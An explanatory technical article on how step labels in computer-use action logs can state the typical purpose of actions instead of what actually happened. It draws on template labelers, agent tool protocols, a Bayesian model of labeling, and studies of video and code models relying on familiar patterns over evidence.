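# Step labels that name a typical purpose instead of the actual one

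## What a step label says and how its purpose can be wrong

An action log is the sequence of low-level operations that software records while a person or an AI agent uses a computer. An entry may be a click, typed text, a command or a tool call (a request that an agent sends to another program), and some logs keep a screenshot with each entry. *Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) represents a log as T = (I₁, I₂, …, Iₙ), in which each interaction Iᵢ = (Oᵢ, Aᵢ) pairs an observation Oᵢ, such as a screenshot, with the action Aᵢ that the user took. The pair does not include the user's reason for the action, so the reader of a log has to infer it.

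A log is hard to read one entry at a time. In *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a screen reader user who presses Tab six times to reach a button that a sighted user points at. Software therefore groups the entries into steps and gives each step a label, a short phrase that readers use to learn what the step was. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which compares the work of people and agents across occupations, defines a step as one or more actions "to accomplish a distinguishable sub-goal" and uses that sub-goal, in ordinary language, as the label. This definition gives every step a purpose but doesn't require that the actions achieved it.

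Someone who has given an agent a task may scan the labels to see how the work went, and open the screenshots only where a label looks odd. Analysts count and compare labels. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues did this and found that agents reproduce fewer of the corrective and help-seeking behaviors that appear in human logs. Software also uses labels. Cohen and colleagues list automation, proactive assistance and personalized memory among the uses for a description of what a user was trying to do. An agent that resumes a half-finished task from such a memory may have little other information, and a wrong label will make it skip work that nobody has done.

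### Operation, purpose and outcome

A step label can name an operation, a purpose, or an outcome. The operation is the physical action, such as clicking the Save button. The purpose is what the person or agent meant to accomplish by it, and the outcome is what changed, or failed to change, as a result. A short phrase can easily mix two of these.

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues separate what a step does from its purpose by labeling each log at four levels. The lowest level is the input itself, e.g. a mouse click. The second pairs what the click did in the interface with what changed, so pressing a button that closes a dialog box becomes select⟨button⟩ → close⟨dialog box⟩. The third level is the method, and the fourth is the goal. They point out that the second level leaves the reason open, since selecting a check box could be part of filtering products or completing a form. Philosophers of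 action have long worked on the same gap. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who moves her head may be indicating agreement or shaking an insect off her ear, and a perfect record of the movement would not show which.

A step can also fail to achieve its purpose, and this happens often enough to matter. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), an evaluation of agents that operate computers, human annotators judged each action in an agent's run against the subgoals of its task. They found that 59.8% of actions advanced a subgoal and 10.6% completed one. Because most subgoals take several actions, the second figure understates the agents' success. A labeled step is closer in size to a whole subgoal. The agents completed 65.3% of all subgoals and attempted another 11.5% without completing them, so about 15% of attempted subgoals remained unfinished. A label that presented one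 of these unfinished subgoals as an accomplishment would have been false.

Rewriting a label can add a purpose to it almost unnoticed. mabl, whose software records tests of web applications, names each step after its operation by default and now also generates descriptions with AI. "Click on the 'Submit' button" becomes "Submit the login form". A default name that spells out which stored variable goes into which text field becomes "Enter the user's email address". The third example in mabl's documentation is an assertion, an automatic check that the page contains what the tester expects. Its default name, a long phrase about the text of a page element, becomes "Verify the success message appears". The new phrases are easier to read, but mabl presents them both as capturing "the intent behind each step" and as describing the step "in terms of what it accomplishes", and a step may not accomplish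 what the tester intended. The second description is doubtful because mabl generates the label when a tester records or edits the step, while the finished test can run many times afterwards with different results.

In login tests, the same operations can serve different purposes. In a code sample on Code Climate, two tests fill in the same account and password fields and submit the same form. The first deliberately supplies a wrong username and expects an error message, with the browser still on the sign-in page. The second expects the site to let the user in. "Submit the login form" fits both tests. For the first, "Enter the user's email address" would be misleading, because the tester has chosen a value that belongs to no valid user, and "Log in" would be false. mabl's guide *Logging into your app* recommends adding an assertion after the login steps to confirm that the login succeeded,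 which would be unnecessary if submitting the form were enough to establish that.

### One label, four cases

Suppose a log from a shopping site contains four actions: the user opens Addresses, clicks Edit, types an address and clicks Save. Software groups them into one step labeled "Switch deliveries to the new address". At least four explanations fit these actions.

| Case | What the user wanted | What happened |
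|---|---|---|
| A | Deliveries at a new address | The site saved the address, and deliveries switched to it |
| B | Deliveries at a new address | The site rejected the postcode, and the old address stayed in place |
| C | Deliveries at the address typed | That address was already the one on file, so saving it changed nothing |
| D | To see the shipping price for the address typed | The site saved the address and displayed a price; the user later changed the address back |

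The label reads equally well in all four cases but is right only in A. In B the switch never took place, and in C there was nothing to switch. D is the most awkward case, because deliveries really were set to go to the new address for a while, but redirecting them was never the user's purpose. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that an action is something an agent does that was "intentional under some description". The user in D intentionally saved an address to see a price. "Switch deliveries to the new address" describes the same clicks but leaves out why she made them.

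The error can now have an exact definition. The typical purpose of a sequence of actions is what actions like these usually serve to accomplish; the actual purpose is what this particular user or agent meant to accomplish by them. A step label commits the error when:

1. it gives the typical purpose of the logged actions as its account of the step, and
2. the step either did not bring that result about or did not have it as its purpose.

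Cases B and C meet the second condition through their outcome, and D meets it through its purpose. Case A meets only the first condition, so its label is correct. But a person, fixed template or language model that goes by what such actions usually accomplish would have produced the same label in the other three cases. A label produced that way is correct in A partly by luck.

How far the label in B can be defended depends on whether its wording marks it as an aim or leaves readers to take it as a result. Read purely as an aim, the label is true in B, since the user did mean to switch deliveries, and arguably true in C as well. But readers consult step labels to find out what happened. Cohen and colleagues require a good description of intent to be faithful, meaning that it "only describes things that actually occur", and in B no switch occurred.

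The actual purpose may also be impossible to recover from the log. Cohen and colleagues mention a person with the task "Delete all emails from sender X" whose mailbox holds no such emails. The log then contains only a search, so a reader could not tell that the goal was deletion. Similarly, a user may choose a flight for its price or its departure time with the same clicks. Cohen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people wrote down the intention behind whole recorded sessions, and their descriptions matched in 80% of web sessions and 76% of phone sessions. Even careful human readers can therefore be expected to disagree about purpose sometimes, and a label that differs from one annotator's opinion is not necessarily an example of the error. The four address cases avoid this difficulty by stipulating what the user wanted.

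### Three faults that are easy to confuse with it

A vague label, such as "Edit account details", is true in all four cases. It tells the reader too little, but it won't give them a false belief about where the parcels are going. Fixing a vague label can even introduce the error, because the usual fix is to add a specific detail, and the typical purpose is the easiest one to think of.

The label "Switch deliveries to the new payment card" names the wrong object, and the log shows this because the user opened Addresses and typed an address. No entry in the four-action log contradicts "Switch deliveries to the new address". In B, the evidence against that label is on the screen after the user clicked Save. In C, it is in the contents of the form before the user typed. In D, it may come only much later, when the user changes the address back.

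Step boundaries can be wrong as well. If the software puts the click on Save into the next step, along with a search for shoes, neither step matches a unit the user would recognize, whatever the labels. This fault is common. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues inspected 136 cases in which their software and a human annotator disagreed about the method level, and 93.4% concerned the grouping: the software had shifted a boundary, merged two segments or split one. In the other 6.6%, both drew the same boundaries but chose different methods. Wrongly named purposes may be more common than this suggests, because their software picks the method from a fixed list of 14 words such as "edit" and "search". Words this vague leave little room for the error; "edit", for example, suits all four address cases.

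Boundaries and purposes do interact in cases like D. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model go through a session backward from its end because "later outcomes help explain earlier low-level actions". A labeler that sees only the four actions ending at Save has no reason to doubt the switch, even if it drew the boundary in exactly the right place. Seeing the user later restore the old address would give it one.

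### What the verb form commits a label to

"Submit the form" has no tense and reads like an instruction or a heading, while "Submitting the form" describes an action in progress. Neither implies that the site accepted the form. "Submitted the form" strictly implies only that the form was sent, but readers will tend to assume that the site accepted it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* (2014), some verb phrases have a result built into their meaning. Crossing the street, for example, is a process that leads to being on the other side. For such phrases, the past progressive does not entail the simple past, so someone who was crossing the street may never have crossed it. The entailment does hold for phrases without a built-in end point, so anyone who was pushing a cart did push a cart. The puzzle of how "was crossing" can be true when "crossed" never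 becomes true is called the imperfective paradox, although Zucchi (2021), in *Progressive*, notes that it is not strictly a paradox.

The best-known attempt at a solution resembles the idea of a typical purpose. The linguist David Dowty proposed that "Mary is building a house" is true at a given time if she completes a house in every "inertia world", meaning every possible continuation of events up to that time in which nothing out of the ordinary happens. The actual world need not be one of them, since lightning may strike Mary first. Zucchi also describes a well-known problem with this rule, which is that "Mary was crossing the street when the bus hit her" can be true even if the bus was already on its way. The ordinary continuation then includes the collision, so Dowty's rule makes the sentence false. The rejected postcode in case B raises a similar problem. Once the user has typed it,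 the normal course of events is a rejection, yet most people would still agree that she was switching her deliveries. So even before anything has gone wrong, what such actions usually lead to can differ from what these actions were about to lead to.

By contrast, "Switched deliveries to the new address" is true only if the deliveries were switched. It is plainly false in B and C, which makes those errors easier to catch. In D it is true, at least until the user changes the address back, but it still misleads because changing the tense doesn't correct a mistaken purpose.

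The bare verb and the -ing form don't logically imply that an action was completed, but readers may assume it was. Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2024), in *Human Temporal Inferences Go Beyond Aspectual Class*, asked 108 native English speakers whether "I was Xing" necessarily means that "I Xed" is also true. For phrases with a built-in end point, the textbook answer is no. Yet answers leaned strongly toward no for only four of 30 such phrases, including "write a novel" and "find a parking spot", and leaned toward yes for 14. One participant described "weighing up the probability" that the person would finish. People often give up on writing a novel but rarely on eating a strawberry. In a follow-up, Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2025), in *World Knowledge Resolves Some Aspectual Ambiguity*, added an explicit interruption, such as a bird stealing the strawberry. Answers then moved toward no for almost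 all the instantaneous events, like reaching a summit, but for only about half of the drawn-out ones, like building a house.

Those experiments used isolated sentences, so applying them to step labels is an inference, though a fairly natural one. Saving an address is much closer to eating a strawberry than to writing a novel, and a reader who sees "Switching deliveries to the new address" in the log of a finished session has good reason to assume that the switch went through. Language models can make the same assumption. *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (Ma and Miyao, 2026) found that six of seven small open-weight models treated "was building" as "built" in at least 94% of test items, though larger Qwen models did far better.

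## Labels produced by fixed templates

The simplest labelers don't interpret a log at all. A template label comes from a fixed rule that maps a kind of action to a phrase, and a person has written both the rule and the phrase in advance. For the address example, such a labeler could work as follows:

1. The recorder logs an event: a left click on a button named Save, on a page whose web address contains "addresses".
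2. The software compares the event with its list of rules and finds one whose conditions match the click, the button and the page.
3. It looks up the phrase stored with that rule, "Switch deliveries to the new address".
4. It displays the phrase as the label of the step.

The site's reply to the click plays no part in any of this.

Products for task mining, which records and analyzes how employees use their computers, work in much the same way. Celonis' *Business Events in Task Mining* describes a feature, still in private preview, that lets an analyst give a generic event such as "Click" a name such as "Create ticket" or "Submit invoice". Each condition combines an event attribute, an operator and a value, and a regular expression (a search pattern for text) can narrow the match. The name then appears in a graph of the business process. When several rules could match, the software needs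 an order of precedence, so ServiceNow's *Categorization rule form in Task Mining* includes a rank field.

The analyst introduces the typical purpose when naming the rule. Celonis recommends starting from a recorded event, because the form then fills in some of the rule's conditions automatically. An analyst who looks at one click on Submit, and knows that people click there to submit invoices, will name the rule after that purpose. A preview lists the other events the rule would match, which helps the analyst check the conditions but is less useful for checking the name, because the same click occurs when the system refuses an invoice. Once the analyst saves the rule, the name changes only if someone edits the rule.

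Celonis' *Labeling Task Mining events* gives an example that uses even less information. Pages whose web address contains ".workday.com/create-invoice/" can get the screen name "Create invoice". This is a reasonable name for the screen, but it would be a wrong description of what an employee did there if they opened the form to look something up and then closed it.

### Labels chosen before the result exists

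A task-mining rule labels events that have already happened, whereas software for AI agents often attaches the label before the action runs. Temporal, for example, runs long programs, called workflows, and records each unit of work, called an activity, so that a workflow can resume after a crash. Hei (2026), in *Label your agent steps*, describes a coding agent that repeatedly plans a change, edits a file, runs the tests and has a language model judge the result. Its calls to the language model all go through one reusable activity, so they look identical in the workflow's history. Hei distinguishes them with the Summary field. The developer writes `summary="Plan changes"` in the call that schedules the activity, and the phrase appears on the scheduled event.

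At that moment the language model has not answered. It may return a plan, a question or something unusable, and the history will show "Plan changes" in each case. When an activity fails, Temporal records the failure separately, and as Hei points out, the summary makes it easier to see which step the workflow was on. The label works well for that, but it can mislead when the activity finishes without an error and produces no plan. The one field that a workflow can rewrite as it runs, Current Details, describes the workflow as a whole. Temporal hides it once the workflow ends and doesn't save it to the event history, so someone reading the history afterwards finds only the summaries.

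A sample in Temporal's *Enriching the user interface* has a timer with the summary "Waiting for payment confirmation". The timer ends after five minutes whether or not anyone has paid.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting language models to outside programs, has a server send its list of tools before any call is made. Each entry can include a display title, such as "Weather Information Provider". The result of a call has an `isError` field but no field for a new title. If an application uses the title as a step label, every call to that tool gets the same label.

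OpenAI's *Reference* describes two phrases that developers of apps inside ChatGPT can preset for a tool, each up to 64 characters long. One shows while the tool runs and the other after it completes. In OpenAI's example of a search tool, they are "Searching…" and "Results ready". The developer writes both before any search runs, even though the second sounds like a report of the outcome. The example tool also returns a text with the number of results, so a search that finds nothing would return "Found 0 results." under the status "Results ready".

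The coding assistant Continue has a similar arrangement with three fixed phrases. In *readCurrentlyOpenFile.ts*, the definition of a tool for reading the open file contains "read the current file" under `wouldLikeTo`, "reading the current file" under `isCurrently`, and "read the current file" again under `hasAlready`. These phrases can track the stages of a call, but none depends on what the file contained or whether one was open.

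VS Code's *Language Model Tool API*, a guide for people who extend Microsoft's code editor, has the developer return the message "Counting the number of tabs" from a preparation function that is separate from the function that counts them. The interface text in JetBrains' *prepareInvocation* warns that the second function may not run after the first, so a message can exist for a count that never happened. Some coding tools do allow the result to change the label. For tools built into VS Code's chat assistant, vscode-copilot-chat's *So you want to write a tool* asks for a progress message and a past-tense message, and offers an optional field, `toolResultMessage`, for text that depends on the result.

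Agent Client Protocol is a standard for communication between coding agents and editors. According to its *Tool Calls* documentation, an agent sends a title when it first reports a call, and a later update may replace it. The first title can easily stay, however. In the documentation's example, the agent announces "Reading configuration file", then sends an update with a new status and the text "Found 3 configuration files...". The update omits the title, so the editor keeps the original, which mentions only one file. A bug in the code editor Cursor had a similar effect. According to a reply in the forum thread *ACP tool_call events for MCP tools contain no tool identity*, Cursor's agent announced each call before it had finished parsing the details, and a guard against duplicate messages then stopped it from sending the complete version.

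### Why such a label carries no information about the outcome

Let A stand for the logged actions, including the page on which each took place, L for the label and O for the outcome. A template labeler computes L = f(A), where f is its table of rules. In information theory, the conditional mutual information I(L; O | A) measures how much the label reveals about the outcome to someone who already knows the actions. One way to write it is

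I(L; O | A) = H(L | A) − H(L | A, O)

where H, the entropy, measures the uncertainty that remains about the label. Someone who knows the actions can work out the label from the rules, so no uncertainty remains. Both terms on the right are zero, and

I(L; O | A) = 0.

In words, segments with the same actions get the same label whatever their outcomes, so the label can't help distinguish those outcomes. The proof also works if O stands for the actual purpose.

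Template labels can still be related to outcomes across different kinds of action. Opening an order history rarely fails, while changing an address sometimes does, so a reader who sees only the labels "Open order history" and "Switch deliveries to the new address" can guess that the first step is more likely to have worked. I(L; O) can therefore be well above zero, but it can never exceed I(A; O), because the label is only a reduced version of the actions. A rule that checked whether the typed postcode had the right number of characters would catch some rejected addresses, but only because the typed text already contained that evidence.

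The argument depends on the rule's inputs, regardless of when the software applies the rule. Celonis lets analysts reprocess old data, so a rule can label a click long after the invoice was accepted or refused. If the conditions mention only the click and its page, the delay adds no information to the label. But a site may open a confirmation page only after a successful save. A rule that matched that page's address would use the result of the save, and L would no longer be a function of A alone.

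### A count of 1,000 address changes

Suppose a log contains 1,000 address sequences with the same four actions. In 900 of them the user switched deliveries to the new address (case A), in 60 the site rejected the postcode (B), in 25 the address was already on file (C), and in 15 the user only wanted to see a shipping price (D). The template labels all 1,000 "Switch deliveries to the new address". That label is correct for 90% of the sequences, but it identifies none of the 100 exceptions.

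A reader who opens one of these steps at random has a 10% chance of landing on an exception, whether or not they read the label first. The label also leaves the entropy of the four cases unchanged at about 0.60 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

The 90% accuracy also depends more on the site and its users than on the labeler. If the site tightened its postcode check, so that 300 attempts failed and only 660 worked, accuracy would fall to 66% even though the labels would be exactly the same.

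### What templates do well

A template takes almost no compute to run. It gives the same action the same label every time, which matters to analysts who count labels. A developer can predict every label by reading the rules and can fix a bad phrase with one edit. Consistency also makes errors easier to estimate. If someone checks a random sample of the address steps by hand and finds that about 10% are exceptions, they can correct the total, though not the individual labels, as long as the mix of cases stays the same.

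A template that names only the operation cannot name the wrong purpose. Steps Recorder, a Windows tool that Microsoft is retiring, produced lines such as "user left-click on Text Editor (edit) in Untitled - Notepad", an example from Microsoft. Celonis builds a similar description by joining attributes of the event, such as a left click on Send. In UiPath's *Steps and actions*, a new step is called "Untitled step" until the software replaces this with the name of the application window, such as Google Chrome. The user can then type a better name, which may give a typical purpose instead of the actual one. "Left click on Save in Addresses" is true in all four address cases, but readers have to work out the purpose themselves.

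Operation labels can also be too broad to be useful. In the coding-agent sessions that SyFI's *TraceLab* analyzes, 423,280 of 743,819 tool calls (56.9%) ran shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. With one title per tool, more than half the steps would be labeled only as commands. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, therefore sorts many commands by form into reading, listing files and searching. Ibrahim's *improve parsed commands*, a change to Codex's code, made these summaries more accurate by covering more programs. For example, `git grep` counts as a search, and `find` without a query counts as listing files. These categories sensibly stay close to the operation, but even such modest labels need some evidence that the operation succeeded, because a command that tries to read a missing file still has the form of a read.

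### Adding a status or a second template

A status field next to the label supplies this kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* stores a command with its status (completed, failed or declined) and, where available, its exit code, the number the program returned when it ended. It specifies that developers should treat the version sent at completion as authoritative. Even if the actions alone determine the label, they don't determine the label and status together, because the status depends on what happened.

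If the shopping site reports every rejected postcode as a failure, the reader can set aside the 60 steps marked "failed", and the label is right for 900 of the remaining 940, or 95.7%. A second template, chosen after the result is known, could also handle case C by displaying "Saved the address already on file" when the saved address matches the previous one.

| What the software uses | Exceptions identified | Exceptions missed | Uncertainty left about the case |
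|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 0 | 100 | 0.60 bits |
| Actions and an accurate failure status | 60 (B) | 40 | 0.28 bits |
| Actions, status and the previous address | 85 (B and C) | 15 | 0.11 bits |

The second and third rows assume that the status describes the save, but it often describes something smaller. Model Context Protocol includes rejected input among the errors that a tool should report, and gives the example of a departure date in the past. A tool made for saving addresses could report a bad postcode the same way. A general-purpose tool for clicking on web pages would more likely report, correctly, that the click went through, so all 60 rejections would be marked as successes. Agent Client Protocol states that the exit of a terminal command and the status of the tool call are independent, so a "completed" call may contain a command that failed. Statuses can also be wrong.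 A reply in another thread on Cursor's forum, *ACP*, acknowledged that the software reported rejected tool calls as "completed".

Templates miss the exception in Case D even if every status is accurate. The save succeeded, so nothing in its result would trigger a different phrase. The evidence of what the user wanted is outside the step, perhaps in the request that started the session.

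## How a language model arrives at a typical purpose

A language model can read the request that started a session, the words on a screenshot and the later steps, so its labels, unlike template labels, can differ between two segments with the same actions. But the model may still write "Switched deliveries to the new address" even though the postcode was rejected. This happens when the log contains no evidence of the rejection or the model gives that evidence too little weight.

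### Labeling as inference

To label a step is to choose between possible accounts of it. Let G stand for one account, such as "the user switched deliveries to a new address", and E for everything the labeler has seen. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives

P(G | E) ∝ P(G) × P(E | G).

The first factor, the prior, is how common the account is among steps with these actions. The second, the likelihood, is how often this evidence would appear if the account were true. A typical purpose has a high prior by definition, so another account becomes more probable only if it fits the evidence much better.

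Cases A and B show how much better. In the earlier count of 1,000 address changes, 900 succeeded (A) and the site rejected 60 (B), so the odds before any screenshot are 15 to 1 in favor of success. Suppose the recorder takes a screenshot after the click on Save. The labeler finds an error message in 80% of the rejections, and misreads some harmless notice as an error in 1% of the successes. When it sees an error, the odds become

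15 × (0.01 / 0.80) ≈ 0.19,

which is a probability of about 16% that deliveries switched.

| What the labeler sees after the click | Successes | Rejections | Probability that deliveries switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screenshot | 900 | 60 | 94% |
| A screenshot with an apparent error | 9 | 48 | 16% |
| A screenshot without one | 891 | 12 | 99% |

Without a screenshot, the labeler can't distinguish successes from rejections, and the probability of success stays at about 94%. If it must choose one account, its best choice is success for all 960 sequences, which will be wrong 60 times. That guess is rational, but the label's wording presents a 94% probability as fact. With the screenshot, the same labeler makes 21 mistakes, missing 12 rejections whose message it never saw and labeling 9 successes as failures.

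If failures are rare enough, the typical purpose can remain the better guess even after a visible error message. With 990 successes for every 10 rejections, the same message lowers the odds of success from 99:1 to about 1.24:1, so success is still slightly more likely, at 55%. The labeler could rely on the message only if it misread fewer successes.

So far the labeler has weighed the evidence correctly. We can model a labeler that discounts the evidence by raising the ratio 0.01/0.80 to a power w, where w = 1 gives the evidence full weight and w = 0 gives it none. At w = 0.5, the odds after an error message are 15 × (1/80)^0.5, or about 1.7 to 1. The labeler then puts the chance that deliveries switched at 63%, even though it has seen the error message.

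This model of the task shows what a labeler should conclude from given frequencies. It does not describe the inside of a neural network, which may contain nothing that corresponds to a prior or a likelihood. The model is useful because it distinguishes missing evidence from discounted evidence. Both lead to the same wrong label, but a better screenshot helps when evidence is missing and may not help when the labeler already has the evidence and discounts it.

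### A pipeline that collects guesses and discards them

Cohen and colleagues studied a task similar to step labeling, in which a model uses the screenshots and actions from a whole session to write a short description of what the user wanted. They hoped to run the software on a phone or in a browser, where private screenshots need not leave the device, so they focused on small models, mainly Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B. Small models did poorly when handling a whole session at once, so the researchers split the work into two stages.

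In the first stage, a model summarizes each interaction separately. It receives the screenshot, the action, and the interactions immediately before and after. The next screenshot may show what a click did. The summary has one field for relevant details on the screen and another for what the user did.

The model also kept adding its own interpretations of the user's purpose. It left out crucial details when asked to be concise, and speculated a great deal when asked for comprehensive summaries that included intent. The researchers solved this by requesting a third field, "speculative intent", which the software deletes before the second stage. For the rejected postcode, the first two fields might contain "address form with a postcode error" and "clicked Save", and the third "wants deliveries at a new address". If all three went into one free-form summary, the next model could easily mistake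 the guess for something that happened.

In the second stage, another model reads the remaining summaries and writes the description. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned this model, training it further on examples of the task. The examples came from two datasets of people carrying out written tasks: Mind2Web, with 2,350 demonstrations on websites, and AndroidControl, with 15,283 in phone apps. The researchers swapped the datasets' usual input and output, so the model had to produce the written task from a record of the actions.

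### Why the training examples taught embellishment

A written task often contains information that a record of the actions can't show. In the session where the user had no emails to delete, the recorded action is a search, but the training target is "Delete all emails from sender X". Training on this example rewards the model for writing "delete" even though nobody deleted anything.

Cohen and colleagues noticed the effect in early experiments, when their fine-tuned model added details that appeared in none of the summaries. They traced this to training examples whose targets contained more information than their inputs, which taught the model to add information sometimes. A summary doesn't show which detail is missing from it, so the additions that most often match the target are presumably the common ones. In terms of Bayes' rule, such training strengthens the prior and teaches the model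 to state inferred details as though they were in the input.

To fix this, the researchers edited the targets, a step they call label refinement. A large language model compared each written task with the summaries, listed which facts the summaries did and didn't support, and rewrote the task without the unsupported ones. The researchers then removed each part of their design in turn and scored the results on Mind2Web. Precision is the share of facts in the model's description that also appear in the written task, recall is the share of the task's facts that the description includes, and F1 combines the two.

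| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 0.814 | 0.746 | 0.752 |
| Without label refinement | 0.756 | 0.773 | 0.738 |
| Without fine-tuning | 0.719 | 0.802 | 0.724 |
| Without separate fields in the summaries | 0.791 | 0.737 | 0.731 |
| Without the interactions before and after | 0.794 | 0.698 | 0.711 |

Without label refinement, precision fell by almost six points and recall rose by almost three. Recall rose because users usually do have the typical purpose, so some of the added details match the assigned task against which the description is scored. F1 fell by only 0.014, less than the standard deviation of 0.016 across repeated scorings. A developer who watched only F1 could conclude that the added details did no harm.

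The version without fine-tuning relied on a prompt and had the lowest precision of all. Its second-stage prompt contains an instruction not to introduce new information and a request for "the most plausible explanation for the user's actions", which is nearly a request for the typical purpose. The researchers also wrote a prompt for a simpler one-stage method, which requires the final answer to begin with an imperative verb. That format allows "Change the delivery address" but has no place for the fact that the site rejected the change.

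Even in the full pipeline, the second model hallucinated 8% of the facts in the descriptions, meaning that the summaries did not support them. Of the rest, 20% were in the summaries but not in the written task, because they were wrong or irrelevant. Cohen and colleagues also reviewed 20 examples by hand. Four contained hallucinations, such as a claim that the user had selected an item when they had not. Six involved a misunderstood screen or action, and some had more than one fault.

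These results come from action logs, so they bear on step labels more directly than the video and code experiments below, but they don't give a rate for this error. The 8% covers every kind of invented fact, and Mind2Web's annotators had checked that the completed actions matched the task, which would have removed most sessions like the one with the rejected postcode. In the sessions that remained, labels that described a step as successful were usually right. The rate for failed steps alone could be much higher.

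AndroidControl had no such check. Even after a language model had cleaned up its written tasks, people who reviewed 100 of them changed about 30%. Cohen and colleagues had experts write descriptions for 100 sessions and also scored the models against those. The full pipeline's F1 rose from 0.596 against the dataset's tasks to 0.701 against the experts' descriptions. A model trained in one stage on the unrefined tasks rose only from 0.565 to 0.590. The smaller gain would be expected if the one-stage model had learned to reproduce details that the sessions didn't show, although the two methods differ in other ways too.

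### Familiar procedures in edited videos

Experiments with video test whether models' answers match the footage when it departs from a familiar sequence. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, tested 12 models that take both video and text, using clips edited so that the expected answer was wrong. In one test, which used cooking videos, the original might show someone cutting vegetables, boiling water, adding seasoning and serving, while the edited version ends with the boiling water. A model that relies on the usual order of a recipe will still answer that the last action was serving. Other clips in this test were completely black or came from unrelated videos.

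The models picked from four answers, so the test doesn't show what they would have written unprompted. For black clips, one option was that the question couldn't be answered from the video. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for 9.3% of ten-second black clips and GPT-5-nano for 56.8%, while people chose it every time. Gemini did much better on reordered clips, answering 69.1% correctly, compared with 24.5% for GPT-5-nano and 94.9% for people.

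On the black, reordered and unrelated clips, between 56% and 70% of each model's errors were the answer that the recipe's standard order would suggest, compared with 2.6% of people's errors. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have produced that answer about a third of the time.

The wording of the question probably contributed, since a list of recipe steps supplies the familiar procedure before the model processes any video. Sethuraman and colleagues examined this in one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When they asked what was happening in the video, it correctly described a black clip as having no visible content. When the question listed the steps of a recipe, its output was the same for a black clip as for a real one.

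They also measured how much the video affected the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Replacing the real video with a black one produced a divergence of 4.27 under the neutral question and 0.48 under the leading one. Replacing it with random noise produced divergences of 1.98 and 0.10, so under the leading question, swapping a cooking video for noise barely changed the model's probabilities.

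Many labelers' prompts contain something like the leading question, such as the user's original request or a list of allowed labels like "Change address" and "Place order". Both are legitimate evidence about purpose, but neither shows whether the step worked, so a model that relies on them too much and the screenshot too little will tend to report the planned result.

Another of the video tests required free text. Sethuraman and colleagues cut a key action out of each of 100 first-person videos and asked models and people to describe the visible actions in one sentence, with explicit instructions not to guess at missing steps. A second language model then compared the sentence with a description of what remained in the clip. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 38% of the time, GPT-5-nano 32% and people 78%. Any extra or inferred detail counted as a failure, so Gemini did not necessarily fill in the missing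 action in the other 62%. But the task closely resembles labeling a log that has no screenshot after the click on Save, where the site's response is missing.

To find where the evidence that a video was playing backward disappeared, the researchers trained simple classifiers to tell from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal activity whether a clip was running forward or in reverse. The classifiers were right 67.9% of the time at the ninth layer of the language model and 53.0% of the time at the 26th, which is close to the output. Guessing would give 50%. The information may survive at the 26th layer in a form that a simple classifier can't detect. Still, the result suggests that evidence can reach a model and then have little effect on its answer, the pattern that a low w describes.

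Not all of this applies to action logs. A log normally lists its actions in order as text, so the labeler doesn't have to work out the sequence from moving pictures, and an error message is visible in a single screenshot. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91.3% of visible oddities, such as an inserted object or a change of color, but only 30.6% of disruptions to the order or continuity of a video. A postcode error is more like the inserted object. The video results are more concerning for a log that never shows the site's response, because noticing that omission is more like detecting a cut.

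### Misleading names in code

Developers name functions after their purpose, much as designers name buttons. But a researcher can give a function a misleading name without changing what the program does. If a model's summary of the code then changes to match the new name, the model has relied on the name more than on the code.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2024), in *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization*, gave Python functions the names of other functions. For example, they renamed a function that extracts a video's identifier from a web address to `train`. They scored the models' summaries from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a human-written description. The score of Google's PaLM 2 fell from 19.23 to 15.69 with the wrong names, but only to 18.72 when they scrambled the letters of the original names. Scrambling a name also removes its useful hint, so most of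 the loss came from the wrong names misleading the model. Meta's larger Llama 2 model scored about the same with wrong names (21.23) as with scrambled ones (21.25), so the wrong names hardly misled it on average, although some individual summaries did follow them.

Names also mislead models in unaltered code. Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues (2024), in *ETF*, describe a Java method called `getJobID` that takes a job's name and only returns −1. IBM's Granite-20B model summarized it as connecting to a database and trying to retrieve the job's identifier. A method with that name would usually do something similar. The summary makes the same error as "Switched deliveries to the new address" in case B, because it reports a usual function that the method did not perform.

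Maharaj and colleagues classed 130 of 411 summaries by seven models (32%) as hallucinated, meaning that they contained at least one wrong statement about a part of the code. They list reliance on names among the causes, along with complex code, gaps in the model's knowledge and outdated comments. Reliance on names therefore led to errors in at most 32% of these summaries.

A model's score could drop after renaming only because the model has lost a helpful clue. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models move toward the meaning of the wrong name. They took misleading names from a second program and asked the model to choose between a description of the program it was shown and a description of the program that supplied the names. In a comparison condition, they replaced the names with neutral placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`.

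| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| LLaMA3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

The percentages are the share of correct choices. With placeholders, three of the four models did practically as well as with the original names, so the code alone gave them enough information. With misleading names, the same three models chose the wrong description in 21% to 27% of cases. In those cases, the name overrode sufficient evidence in the code. The effect was weaker in the summaries the models wrote in their own words, which moved toward the description of the second program but remained closer to the correct one.

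Shen and colleagues showed some models examples of misleading names, warned them that names might have been altered, and told them to replace the names with placeholders before answering. Several scores improved, but none of these measures closed the gap. A prompt that warns a labeler against assumptions may well have a similarly limited effect.

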